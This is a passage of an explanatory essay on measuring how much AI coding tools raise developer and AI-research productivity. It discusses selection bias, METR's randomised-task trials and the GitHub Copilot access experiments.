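# Estimating how much AI tools raise output in AI research and development

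## What has to be estimated, and why comparing users with non-users fails

AI laboratories use their own models to build the next ones. At companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, engineers give work to coding agents, which are programs built on a language model that write, run and correct code from a short instruction. Researchers use the same agents to set up experiments and analyse the results. Uplift is the factor by which such tools multiply output, so an uplift of 1.2 means that people produce 20% more than they would without the tools. Estimates vary widely. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reports that experienced open-source developers took 19% longer to complete tasks with AI in the first half of 2025. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which Anthropic's engineers estimated their own gain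 at about four times.

Forecasters want to know how much AI raises research output because better models may speed up the people who build models. If they do, improvements will arrive sooner than a trend fitted to past years would predict. METR says it studies the question because capabilities have grown rapidly for five years, and judging future risk depends on whether to expect an acceleration. In the feedback model of Cunningham and colleagues, progress would keep accelerating without extra staff or computing power if each further point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite score of model ability, raised research productivity by at least 15%. The fourfold gain works out at 9% a point, and they think fourfold is very likely too high. Redwood Research's post *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, named after an Anthropic model, says its author would expect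 very capable AI substantially earlier if uplift proved much higher than the author now believes. The author also guesses that some people at Anthropic would expect it later if uplift proved lower than they think.

### The counterfactual and selection bias

Suppose a developer finishes 12 tasks in March with a coding agent. Her uplift depends on how many she would have finished that month, on the same project, without it. That number is the counterfactual, and nobody can observe it because she worked that month with the agent.

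Write Y(1) for a person's output with the tool and Y(0) for the same person's output without it. The average effect is the mean of the difference over some stated group of people:

$$\text{average effect} = E[\,Y(1) - Y(0)\,]$$

The uplift factor is one plus the average effect divided by the mean of Y(0). Evaluators need to specify the output, the group and the counterfactual. For example, "without the tool" might mean without any AI or with last year's AI, and the two give different answers. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) objects that the word "uplift" presupposes an increase, and recommends that evaluators instead state which system's effect they estimate, on what outcome, for whom and compared with what.

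What anybody can observe is the output of users with the tool and the output of non-users without it. Take the difference between those two averages, then add and subtract what the users would have produced without the tool. The raw gap splits in two:

$$\underbrace{E[Y(1)\mid\text{users}] - E[Y(0)\mid\text{non-users}]}_{\text{raw gap}} = \underbrace{E[Y(1)-Y(0)\mid\text{users}]}_{\text{effect on users}} + \underbrace{E[Y(0)\mid\text{users}] - E[Y(0)\mid\text{non-users}]}_{\text{selection bias}}$$

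Selection bias is the gap that would have existed between these same two groups of people if nobody had had the tool. It can be larger than the effect itself. Imagine a company with equal numbers of strong developers and others, where AI makes every one of them 20% more productive:

| | Strong developers | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks a month without AI | 10 | 5 |
| Tasks a month with AI | 12 | 6 |
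| Share who adopt AI | 80% | 20% |

Because the groups are equal in size, 80% of users are strong developers, compared with 20% of non-users. Users average 0.8 × 12 + 0.2 × 6 = 10.8 tasks, and non-users average 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 5 = 6.0. Someone comparing these averages would conclude that AI raises output by 80%.

Without AI, the users would have averaged 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 5 = 9.0 tasks. So of the raw gap of 4.8 tasks, 1.8 are the effect of the tool (20% of 9.0) and 3.0 are selection bias. A bigger sample would shrink the margin of error but not the bias, so data on a million developers who adopted in these proportions would still give an estimate of 80%.

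In this example, the table records ability, so we can remove the bias by comparing developers of equal ability. Strong users finish 12 tasks and strong non-users finish 10. Among weaker developers, users finish 6 and non-users finish 5. The difference is 20% in both groups. But this method works only if users and non-users of equal ability are otherwise alike. Real records seldom include ability, let alone enthusiasm, deadlines or the state of the codebase. The bias can also run the other way if struggling developers adopt first, in which case the raw gap understates the effect and may even be negative.

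A similar problem affected *CodeReviewBench* (2026), which compared AI code-review tools by how often developers acted on their output. Teams choose their own tools, so a tool's score partly reflects the teams that picked it. GitHub Copilot scored slightly below the others in the raw comparison (−0.015), but it was also unusually common in projects with a single developer or little engagement. After a statistical adjustment for the size of the change, the number of reviewers, the programming language and other recorded features, its estimated effect became slightly positive (+0.012). For most of the 12 tools, the adjustment shrank the effect but changed the ranking little. The adjustment could correct only for differences that the data recorded.

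Any estimate of uplift therefore needs an argument about the selection term. If a coin toss decides who gets the tool, the term is zero on average. Otherwise, the analyst has to argue that some other comparison removes it. Economists use "identification" for the assumptions under which a comparison in the data equals a causal effect.

### The chain of outputs

Even a perfect comparison measures the effect on only one of many possible outputs. A tool may cut the time per task, which may lead to more code. More code may lead to more merged changes (changes accepted into a project's shared codebase), and those may lead to more releases (packaged versions of a program). In an AI laboratory, the code is also used for experiments, which produce research results that speed up AI progress.

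A gain at one link does not fully carry over to the next, because each link needs work that the tool may not have sped up. Suppose a developer spends half her week writing code and the other half reviewing it and deciding what to build. If the code appeared instantly but each piece still needed the same reviewing and deciding, she could at most double her output.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, estimated the effect at several stages of production for the same people, using records of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site that hosts software projects. Developers who had adopted autocomplete and then two successive kinds of agent produced an estimated 17.3 times as many lines of code as they would have without these tools. The estimated factor was 3.9 for files touched, 2.8 for commits (sets of changes saved as a unit), 2.5 for pull requests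 (proposals to merge a change), 1.5 for projects worked on and 1.3 for releases. Commits therefore rose by 180% and releases by 30%, so the pass-through, the share of a gain at one stage that reaches a later one, was about one sixth. The data are observational, so each factor may be off, but using the factor for lines of code as the uplift in finished software would overstate it by more than a factor of ten.

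The figures that laboratories publish about themselves tend to come from early in the chain. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Kwa (2026) points out that coding is only part of a researcher's job, so eight times the code does not mean eight times the research. In his own models, researchers' output still more than doubles, though others at METR disagree with that conclusion.

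Two quantities near the end of the chain are easy to confuse. Researcher uplift is the factor by which AI tools multiply one researcher's output while computing power stays fixed. Overall speed-up is the factor by which they multiply the pace of a laboratory's AI progress, which depends on computing power as well as labour. The essay *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration* also distinguishes faster labour from faster progress. It measures acceleration only after people have had time, for instance six months, to fit a new AI into their work, so a measurement from the first weeks would not capture the quantity it defines. Uplift and speed-up may differ greatly. Redwood Research quotes an estimate by Anthropic that doubling the pace of overall progress through researcher uplift would take roughly ten times the uplift the company observes.

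### Time saved and value added

Tools also change which tasks people take on. In a note on task substitution, METR (2026) illustrates the consequences with a software engineer who divides an eight-hour day equally between documents and pull requests, each of which takes an hour. AI then halves the time for a pull request but doesn't speed up documents. If she still spends four hours on each kind of work, she produces four documents and eight pull requests, up from four of each.

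Her productivity uplift is 33% measured on her old day's work, which would now take six hours instead of eight, and 50% measured on her new day's work, which takes eight hours but would once have taken twelve. The gain in value lies between the two, depending on how well extra pull requests make up for documents she didn't write. METR's illustration sets value equal to the square root of the number of documents times the number of pull requests, so the value of her day's work rises from 4 to about 5.7, or 41%.

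In general, under some simplifying assumptions,

$$\text{uplift on old tasks} \le \text{uplift in value} \le \text{uplift on new tasks}$$

Measuring uplift on the old tasks leaves out what she gains by moving towards work that AI has sped up. The new tasks include things she would never have attempted without that speedup, so counting the hours they would once have taken exaggerates the gain. The measures differ more when AI saves more time per task. If a pull request used to take five hours and now takes one, the three uplifts become 67%, 124% and 200% for the same person on the same day. METR uses the term "Cadillac tasks" for work that people do only because AI has made it so much quicker. The hours apparently saved on such work can be enormous while its value is small.

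The ranking assumes that people know which tasks AI speeds up and divide their time to produce the most value. METR concedes that the ranking could reverse when they don't. The first assumption is doubtful, because developers in METR's early-2025 trial overestimated the effect of AI on their own working time by an average of 40 percentage points.

Self-reports show a gap between speed and value in the expected direction. In spring 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much faster AI made their tasks and how much more value they produced with it. The median answer for speed was three times, while three questions about value gave medians between 1.4 and two times. These are opinions from a convenience sample, and METR suspects that the answers are too high, but they suggest that a survey about speed would give a forecaster a different number from a survey about value. METR considers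 value closer than speed to a person's contribution to AI progress, but harder for respondents to think about.

### Recurring threats

A handful of problems come up in nearly every attempt to estimate uplift:

- Selection of people: those who adopt a tool would often have produced more, or less, than the others anyway.
- Selection of tasks: people use AI where they expect it to help, so, as METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) warns, savings measured on those tasks probably overstate the gain across a whole working day.
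- Timing of adoption: a developer may take up a tool just as a busy project begins, and a before-and-after comparison then credits the tool with the project's burst of activity.
- Spillovers: one person's tool use can change the output of people in the comparison group, for example by giving a colleague without the tool more code to review.
- Mismeasured output: code can become longer without doing more, and developers can split the same work into more pieces.
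- Tools that change during the study: Demirer and colleagues' data run from 2022 to 2026, and their estimated gain in commits grows from 40% with autocomplete alone to 180% with all the later agents, so a single average over those years would describe no tool that anyone used.

Even in an experiment, the tasks developers choose to submit can also bias an estimate downwards. In METR's second trial, 30% to 50% of developers said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to risk doing them without AI, and AI would probably have helped most on those tasks. Comparison groups are also weakened because people who look like non-users may be using AI privately. Demirer and colleagues dealt with this by comparing each adopter with a similar developer from the same week one year earlier.

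Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, reviewed 45 papers on AI coding assistants and found 187 different measures of productivity and related outcomes, with a typical study using about five. Of the 27 papers that set out to study productivity, only 15 discussed any confounder (a factor, such as experience, that could distort the comparison) in connection with their results. Positive findings were more common where studies relied on perceptions than where they used objective measures or statistical tests. This is roughly what one would expect if perceptions overstate the gains, but it is weak evidence because the studies differ in so many other ways.

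### What AI research adds

Most causal studies observe software developers, whose work leaves a dated record of commits, pull requests and releases. AI research involves a lot of programming, so some of this evidence carries over. But a researcher with an idea for a better training method usually has to train a model to test it, and faster programming does not shorten the training run. The interviews with AI researchers in Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* suggest that computing power for experiments would probably be a bottleneck even if cognitive labour became abundant. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of the computing power OpenAI spent on research and development in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs.

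Judgement about what to try, which researchers call taste, matters more when each attempt is expensive. According to Forethought, AI could probably get significantly more insight out of limited computing power by designing better experiments and choosing better research directions. It is hard to say whether AI can do this reliably yet. Cunningham and colleagues cite one study in which AI-generated research ideas were rated highly compared with human ones, and another that found weaknesses in both taste and execution. An uplift measured on programming tasks could therefore overstate the uplift to researchers if they spend much of their time choosing experiments and waiting for them, or understate it if the tools lead them to run better experiments.

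## Randomising tasks: METR's two trials with open-source developers

Randomly deciding who may use AI removes selection bias, but developers differ so much in speed that such a trial needs many of them. METR's two trials randomised tasks instead. Each developer did some tasks with AI and some without, so the trials largely compared work by the same person. This worked reasonably well in early 2025. By the end of that year, more and more developers were unwilling to do half their work without AI, and METR concluded that its new data were unreliable.

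### How the trials worked

For the early-2025 trial, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited regular contributors to large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. METR paid them $150 an hour. Each task went through the same steps:

1. The developer lists a real piece of work from her own project, typically a bug report or a feature request. She splits anything likely to take more than two hours.
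2. She forecasts how long the task would take with AI and how long without it.
3. A simulated coin toss assigns the task to "AI allowed" or "AI disallowed".
4. She does the work, usually while recording her screen, and submits it to the project, where another developer typically reviews it.
5. She reports how much time she spent before and after the review.

Developers define each task before it is randomly assigned to be done with or without AI, so they cannot save the easy tasks for when AI is not allowed. They also cannot inflate the result by splitting the work into more tasks once AI is allowed.

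Developers could choose not to use AI on "AI allowed" tasks, so the trial estimates the effect of being allowed to use it. The difference between being allowed to use AI and using it was small. In the recordings that the researchers labelled, developers used AI on 83.6% of the tasks where it was allowed, and there were three cases of cheating in 54 recordings.

The quantity of interest is the proportional change in completion time:

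$$S = \frac{E[\text{time with AI allowed}]}{E[\text{time with AI disallowed}]} - 1$$

Becker and colleagues estimate it with a log-linear regression, which in its simplest form is

$$\log(\text{time}_i) = \alpha + \beta\,\text{AI}_i + \gamma \log(\text{forecast}_i) + \varepsilon_i$$

Here AI is 1 if task *i* was randomly assigned to allow AI and 0 otherwise, the forecast is the developer's own estimate of the time without AI, and ε is everything else that affects how long the task takes. The estimated change in time is e^β − 1. Taking logarithms turns the effect into a percentage, which suits tasks that last anywhere from minutes to hours.

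Because the regression includes the forecast, it compares tasks of similar expected length. By chance, the tasks assigned to the AI arm were slightly longer. Average completion times differed by 34% between the arms, and the regression reduced this difference to 19%. Developers made their forecasts before the coin toss, so AI could not have influenced them.

Even with randomisation, the estimate depends on some assumptions. Work on one task must not change the time another task takes. If a developer learned something from an AI explanation on Monday and used it on Tuesday's task without AI, the two arms would look more alike than they should. Developers must also finish tasks and report their time in the same way in both arms. The developers chose the order of their tasks after seeing the assignments, and Becker and colleagues could not tell whether this affected the result.

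### The early-2025 result

Between February and June 2025, 16 developers completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. They mainly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. That is an uplift of 1/1.19, or 0.84, in tasks finished per hour. Much more capable models have since replaced these, so the figure is now historical.

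The developers had expected AI to shorten their tasks by 24%. After the trial, they believed it had shortened them by 20%. Outside experts' predictions were further off, with 34 economists predicting a reduction of 39% and 54 machine-learning specialists predicting 38%.

Developers were fairly good at predicting how long a task would take. Their forecasts correlated with actual times at 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without. But they misjudged how much difference AI made, which is understandable because they never saw how long the same task would have taken under the other condition. Some participants found working with AI less effortful and may have assumed it was also faster, but the trial did not test this. Davison, in *Does AI really make coding faster?*, quotes Nate Rush, who co-led the trial, as saying that the work does not fully explain the gap between the perceived and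 actual effect.

The gap is a good reason to distrust self-reported savings, including those in METR's 2026 survey of technical workers. But it can't be used to correct them, because nobody knows whether users of later agents misjudge their savings by the same amount, or even in the same direction.

### Explanations and objections

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown, using recordings, surveys, interviews and comparisons between subsets of tasks. They found evidence that five contributed and evidence against six. For the other ten, the evidence was mixed or absent. They describe this analysis as speculative because 246 tasks are too few to split into many subsets.

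One of the five is over-optimism itself. Developers could stop using AI whenever it slowed them down, so permission to use it should not have cost them time unless they misjudged it. The other four concern the developers and their projects:

- They knew their code extremely well, having worked on their projects for an average of five years.
- The projects were large, with over 1.1 million lines of code on average, and developers said that AI handled large codebases badly.
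- AI output was unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions, and one spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before discarding the result and doing the work by hand.
- Much of what the developers knew was not written down. For example, a maintainer may know that an odd-looking line has to stay because older programs depend on it.

The recordings show that developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up when AI was allowed. They spent time writing prompts, about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output, and 4% waiting for it. They were also idle somewhat more often.

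Critics of the trial often point to the developers' lack of practice. Although 93% had used language models before, only 44% had used Cursor. Becker and colleagues reply that developers with earlier Cursor experience slowed down by a similar amount, and that they saw no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use. This is decent evidence against a quick learning effect, but we can infer little from it about the gains from a year of daily use. The researchers accept that much more experience could have produced a speed-up.

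The researchers largely agree with the objection about familiarity with the codebase. Before each coin toss in the latter half of the trial, developers rated their experience with that type of task, and AI slowed them down more on the types they knew well. It could help a great deal on unfamiliar work. One developer who had never used Git hooks (scripts that run automatically when somebody saves a change) thought the job would have taken three more hours without AI. These findings don't undermine the 19% figure for the people in the trial, but they do limit who else it applies to. Becker and colleagues say their results are compatible with large speed-ups on small new projects or in unfamiliar code.

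The sample was also small. The confidence interval only just excludes zero, so the true slowdown for these developers could have been slight. Becker and colleagues got similar results with other statistical methods and ways of measuring time, but these checks don't measure how much the effect would vary in other settings. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study* estimates that variation by assuming that the effect of AI differs between trials as much as effects do in medical and economic experiments. On that assumption, 95% of repeat trials would find something between a 55% reduction in time and a 193% increase, and the probability of a slowdown is between 66% and 79%. The range is so wide mainly because of the variation taken from medicine and economics, which could be too large or too small for coding tools. It is still a good reason not to treat one trial as a measurement of AI's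 effect on developers in general.

Taking part in a trial may have changed how people worked. Several developers said they sometimes overused AI because of the experiment. Developers overall also wrote 47% more code per forecast hour when AI was allowed, which may mean they did more within each task. But those who said AI had expanded their tasks slowed down less than the others, when they should have slowed down more if extra work explained the slowdown.

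Becker and colleagues also raised the concern that people who relied heavily on AI might decline to take part, but they classed its effect as unclear. This concern attracted less attention, but in the next trial it became METR's main reason for distrusting the data.

### The trial begun in August 2025

METR began its second trial in August 2025, with newer tools and more developers. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports data from 57 developers, 143 code repositories and more than 800 tasks. Ten developers had taken part in the original trial. The other 47 came from a more varied set of projects, including smaller and newer ones. The procedure was essentially the same, but METR now paid developers $50 an hour.

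| Group | Change in task time with AI allowed | Confidence interval | Uplift in tasks per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84 |
| Late 2025, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22 |
| Late 2025, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04 |

Both late-2025 intervals include zero, so these results alone do not establish that AI saved time. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes the new data as suggesting "material acceleration", but the fuller account is more guarded. It concludes, partly from conversations with participants, that AI probably speeds developers up more than it did a year earlier, but calls the data very weak evidence of how much.

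The swing from +19% to −18% is not a reliable measure of a year's progress in AI. Only ten of the original 16 developers returned, and they worked for a third of the pay on tasks that they chose under different conditions. If large, familiar codebases had caused the original slowdown, the new developers, who worked on smaller and newer projects, should have gained more from AI than the returning group. Their estimated gain was smaller, although the intervals overlap so much that this could easily be chance. The later trial therefore does not confirm that large, familiar codebases caused the slowdown.

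### Why METR distrusts the new data

The most serious problem was that a growing share of developers told METR they would not want to do half their work without AI, even for pay and on tasks of their own choosing. One participant compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. People who expect the most from AI have the strongest reason to decline to take part, so if they are even roughly right about their own gains, the trial loses the developers with the highest uplift.

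Developers who did take part could still hold back individual tasks, and 30% to 50% said they had. One avoided submitting work that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Randomisation cannot correct for this, because it makes the two arms comparable only for the tasks that developers submit.

The cut in pay probably made both problems worse. A developer might put up with a slow day for $150 an hour but not for $50. METR thinks higher expectations of AI were the main cause, but the pay and the tools changed together, so the trial cannot separate their effects.

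Some developers also failed to finish tasks that were randomly assigned to the no-AI arm, and one finished none of them. Unlike refusal, this happens after randomisation, so it undermines the comparison between the two arms. Suppose a developer expects several tasks to take an hour each, but some turn out to be much harder. If she abandons the hard ones when she has to work without AI but completes them when AI is allowed, the average time without AI will be too low and AI will look less useful than it is. Adjusting for her forecasts does not help, since she forecast an hour for all of them.

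Finally, some developers ran several agents at once. A developer might spend ten minutes instructing an agent, work on something unrelated for 40 minutes while it runs, and then spend ten minutes checking the result. If she reports that the task took an hour, the trial counts the agent's running time as her own and understates the saving. Reporting 20 minutes is closer to what a forecaster wants, but she has to reconstruct that figure from a day of interruptions. This problem rarely came up in the early-2025 trial because developers spent so little time waiting for AI.

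METR considers a few other problems less severe. Code quality, the number of tests and the amount of documentation sometimes differed between the arms. In those cases, the trial compared the time taken to produce two different products.

### How much withheld tasks can matter

In a hypothetical set of 100 tasks that would each take an hour without AI, AI would shorten 60 by 10% and the other 40 by 60%. Developers submit all 60 of the tasks that AI would shorten less, but withhold 30 of the other 40 because they are unwilling to do them without AI.

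| | Tasks | Hours without AI | Hours with AI | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All work | 100 | 100 | 60 × 0.9 + 40 × 0.4 = 70 | 30% |
| Submitted work | 70 | 70 | 60 × 0.9 + 10 × 0.4 = 58 | 17% |

The trial would measure a reduction of 17% when the true reduction is 30%, even with a fair coin and honest reporting. Adding more developers would not reduce the bias if they withheld tasks in the same proportions. The bias would also remain under a log-linear model, which weights the tasks differently and would give 20%, compared with 35% if applied to all the tasks.

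METR points out that selection seems to affect only a minority of developers and tasks, which limits this kind of bias. Suppose that the trial missed work amounting to 30% of the new developers' hours, and that the measured reduction of 4% was correct for the rest. For the reduction across all their work to be 30%, AI would have to shorten the missing work by about 91%. That is conceivable, since the participant's 20-hour tasks that AI could finish in two hours would be shortened by 90%, but such tasks would have to make up nearly a third of everybody's work. We can't tell from the survey how common they are, because the 30% to 50% figure is the share of developers who withheld any tasks at all, not the share of work they withheld.

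Some of the withheld work may also be Cadillac tasks, which developers would never have done by hand. Leaving out all the withheld tasks understates uplift, but counting them at the hours they would have taken by hand may overstate it. METR's view that its estimate is likely a lower bound is therefore best supported for work that developers would have done anyway.

### An outside reanalysis

METR published the data, so others could look for signs of selection. If AI helps much more on some submitted tasks than on others, it is more plausible that including the missing tasks would have changed the result.

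*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimates that tasks took 6% less time with AI across the whole sample. The reduction was 12% on tasks where developers had forecast that AI would save at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. A separate model that allowed the effect to vary by developer gave an average reduction of 7%, and 25% for the developer who appeared to gain the most.

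TFD then roughly adjusts for selection by assuming that half of all tasks and developers are missing, and that the missing ones resemble those with the largest gains in the data. The combined reduction is 20%, an uplift of 1.25. TFD chose assumptions that favour a large effect and does not present the figure as a best guess.

These estimates only weakly support METR's worry about selection. TFD chose the one-hour threshold after trying others, partly because it produced a larger difference between the groups, and the analysis does not report margins of error. The difference between 5% and 12% could be noise. However, the true figure could be higher than 20%, because the method assumes that missing tasks look like the best ones in the sample, and developers kept out the tasks that would shrink from 20 hours to two.

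### Redesigning the experiment

METR proposes several next steps, including records of AI use, better questionnaires and tests of agents working alone. Three of the proposals would keep a randomised comparison between people working under different conditions.

Short, intensive trials are the smallest change. A developer who won't give up AI for months might do so for a few days, especially for more money. METR could probably afford this at the scale of its early-2025 trial, where 246 tasks of about two hours each took roughly 490 hours, or about $74,000 in wages at $150 an hour. Better pay would make developers less likely to refuse to take part or to withhold tasks, though perhaps not those who value AI most. A few days is too short for people to reorganise their work around a new tool, so the result could miss gains that take months to appear.

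Randomising developers would mean that each person either uses AI for everything or does without it. Nobody could then withhold a task because of what the coin might decide for it. But a developer would have to risk losing AI altogether, so more would refuse or drop out. The estimate would also be less precise. Suppose *J* developers each do *m* tasks, σ_d is the spread in speed between developers and σ_e the spread between one developer's tasks, both in logarithms. If AI has the same proportional effect on everyone, the standard errors are approximately

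$$SE_{\text{tasks}} = \frac{2\sigma_e}{\sqrt{Jm}} \qquad\qquad SE_{\text{developers}} = \frac{2\sqrt{\sigma_d^2 + \sigma_e^2/m}}{\sqrt{J}}$$

With 57 developers doing 14 tasks each, and illustrative spreads of 0.3 between developers and 0.6 between one developer's tasks, the standard error is about 4% if tasks are randomised and 9% if developers are. Giving each developer more tasks does little to reduce the 9%, because the error from differences between developers shrinks only when more people take part.

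In a fixed-task experiment, researchers give all participants the same task under different conditions, so participants cannot withhold tasks. But it is hard to choose a task that resembles real work. Becker and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which AI made developers 56% faster at writing a basic web server, a simple, self-contained task that is probably similar to many examples in the models' training data. Developers in such a trial also lack the years of familiarity with the code that seem to have mattered in the early-2025 trial.

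*We need to get serious about uplift studies* proposes a cheaper version with about 50 tasks, costing around $10,000 for each new model, or perhaps ten times that for specialists such as AI researchers. Engineers would do the tasks with the latest AI, and the people running the study would estimate how long the same tasks take without it. Nobody would have to work without AI, but this estimate would replace the control group, and developers and experts got this kind of estimate wrong in METR's trial.

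METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, published in November 2026, describes a later pilot that compared two AI models on a fixed task. Participants had eight hours of active working time to make a fine-tuning script run faster. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, so the task is closer to AI research than most open-source maintenance is. METR randomly gave each participant either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, both made by Anthropic. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that the Opus 4.6 group reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

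Everybody in the pilot had AI, which removes the main reason people gave for refusing to join the earlier trial. The 1.8 is therefore the gain over Opus 4.6, and the uplift over working without AI would be 1.8 multiplied by the uplift from Opus 4.6 on the same task. If Opus 4.6 raised output by a factor of 1.2, the total would be about 2.2, and if it tripled output, the total would be 5.4. A series of such trials could track how quickly uplift grows from model to model without measuring the first model's uplift over working without AI.

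The pilot also uses a single optimisation problem with a clear score, so participants can run the script and see whether it got faster. Researchers deciding which experiment is worth a week of computing power get much slower and less certain feedback, and neither the pilot nor the two earlier trials measured how much AI helps with that decision.

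## Randomising access: the Copilot experiments at three companies

A company that has not yet given its developers an AI tool can choose at random who gets it first, and then count everything both groups produce. Developers then cannot keep the tasks they would hate to do by hand out of the experiment, which they could do when METR randomised task by task. But the company controls only who is allowed to use the tool. Some of those developers will ignore it, and some of the others will find a way to get it.

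*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) analyses three experiments that randomised developers' access to GitHub Copilot. They covered 4,867 developers at Microsoft, the consultancy Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer. The experiments used Copilot as it existed in 2022 and 2023, when it was an autocomplete tool that suggested the next few lines as a developer typed. Coding agents now do far more, so the size of the measured effect is out of date. The design is still in use, for example in *Generative AI in Action* (2026), which applies it to customer-service staff at the Chinese retailer Alibaba.

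### How the companies ran the experiments

All three companies wanted to know whether to adopt Copilot, and they set up the experiments around their own business needs. Cui and colleagues received the data afterwards.

| | Microsoft | Accenture | Unnamed manufacturer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers analysed | 1,521 | 316 | 3,030 |
| Start | September 2022 | July 2023 | September 2023 |
| Unit of randomisation | Individuals and teams | Individuals | Teams |
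| Form of the offer | Email | Email, training, encouragement from managers | Invitation |
| Control group gets access | April 2023 | December 2023 | Within about six weeks |

At Microsoft, only 8.5% of the developers who received the offer signed up in the first two weeks. The company sent two reminders in February 2023, and uptake reached 42.5% within two weeks. Soon afterwards, members of the control group heard about AI coding tools and asked for Copilot too, so Microsoft ended the experiment early. At Accenture, training and encouragement from managers raised uptake faster, and it levelled off at just over 60% after a month or two.

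According to the trial's registry entry, *The Effects of Generative AI on High Skilled Work* (Peng, 2024), the manufacturer randomly assigned 432 teams to six start weeks, in roughly equal numbers. There was no permanent control group, so each week's comparison is between teams that already had an invitation and teams still waiting for one. Because the order was random, the early teams should resemble the late ones, which would not be true if keen teams had been able to go first.

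### From access to use

Comparing users with non-users would reintroduce selection bias, because developers chose whether to take up the offer. Comparing everyone who got the offer with everyone who didn't avoids this bias, but it measures the effect of the offer, called the intention-to-treat effect. If most people ignore the offer, this effect will be small even when the tool is very useful.

An instrumental variable connects the two. An instrument is a source of variation that changes whether people use a tool and affects their output in no other way. Random assignment can serve as one. Write Z = 1 for people who get the offer and Z = 0 for the control group, D for use of the tool (1 or 0) and Y for output. Then

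$$\text{effect of use} = \frac{E[Y\mid Z=1]-E[Y\mid Z=0]}{E[D\mid Z=1]-E[D\mid Z=0]}$$

If 40% of the offered group and 10% of the control group use the tool, and the offered group produces 6% more, the implied effect of use is 6% divided by the difference in usage rates (0.3), or 20%.

The division works because the population contains three kinds of people:

| | Share | If offered | If not offered |
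|---|---|---|---|
| Eager adopters | 10% | Use it | Use it anyway |
| People moved by the offer | 30% | Use it | Don't use it |
| Refusers | 60% | Don't use it | Don't use it |

Eager adopters use the tool whether or not they are offered it, and refusers never use it, so the offer doesn't affect their output. The whole difference in output must come from the 30% who use the tool only because they were offered it. If the control group averages 10 tasks a month and the offered group averages 10.6, the extra 0.6 tasks per person works out to 2 extra tasks for each person in that 30% (0.6 ÷ 0.3), which is 20% of the control average.

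Economists call people who use the tool only because they were offered it "compliers", and the effect on them the "local average treatment effect". We can work out how many compliers there are, but we can't identify all of them, because a user in the offered group may be a complier or someone who would have used the tool without the offer.

The 20% is also a share of the control group's average output, which may differ from what compliers would have produced. If compliers would ordinarily finish 8 tasks a month, 2 more is an uplift of 1.25. Cui and colleagues similarly express their results as a percentage of the control group's average before the experiment.

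To use all their data, they estimate the effect from weekly records:

$$y_{it} = \beta D_{it} + \mu_i + \gamma_t + \varepsilon_{it}$$

Here *y* is developer *i*'s output in week *t*, and *D* switches to 1 when she first uses Copilot. The term μ accounts for anything constant about her, such as skill, and γ accounts for anything that affects everybody in a given week, such as a holiday. The estimate of β uses only the part of *D* that random assignment predicts, so a developer who signs up because she has a busy month ahead does not distort the comparison.

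### Whom the estimate describes

The 20% in the example may be far from the effect on everyone else. Suppose eager adopters gain 50%, and refusers would gain 5% if they used the tool. If people in all three groups ordinarily produce the same amount, the average gain from everyone using the tool would be 0.1 × 50 + 0.3 × 20 + 0.6 × 5 = 14%. If refusers would instead lose 10%, the average would be 5%. The experiment would find the same 6% difference in both cases, because the offer doesn't change whether eager adopters or refusers use the tool.

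Cui and colleagues point out that estimates based on compliers, the developers who took the tool when they could get it, may overstate or understate the average developer's gain. Those who respond to an email may be juniors who still read all their emails and have the most to gain, or they may be people who write little code and therefore gain less.

Stronger encouragement also changes who the compliers are. The people who signed up after Microsoft's first email needed little persuading, and the reminders added many who had ignored it for months. At Accenture, some developers may have tried Copilot mainly to please their managers. In their online appendix, Cui and colleagues suggest this as one reason the estimated effect might be lower at Accenture than at Microsoft, where people were freer to decide whether to sign up based on how much they expected to benefit.

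The estimate also depends on the definition of use. Cui and colleagues count a developer as an adopter from her first use, even if she stops a week later, so they estimate the effect of starting to use Copilot. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter definition in an experiment with 7,137 office workers at 66 firms. Workers who randomly received a licence for Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for email, documents and meetings, spent 1.3 fewer hours a week on email. For workers who used it in at least half of the weeks because they received a licence, the estimated reduction was 3.6 hours a week.

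More than 90% of the workers with licences used the assistant at least once, so counting any use would have given a figure close to 1.3. The figure of 3.6 assigns the entire saving to regular users, so it is too high if occasional users also saved time.

### Testing the conditions

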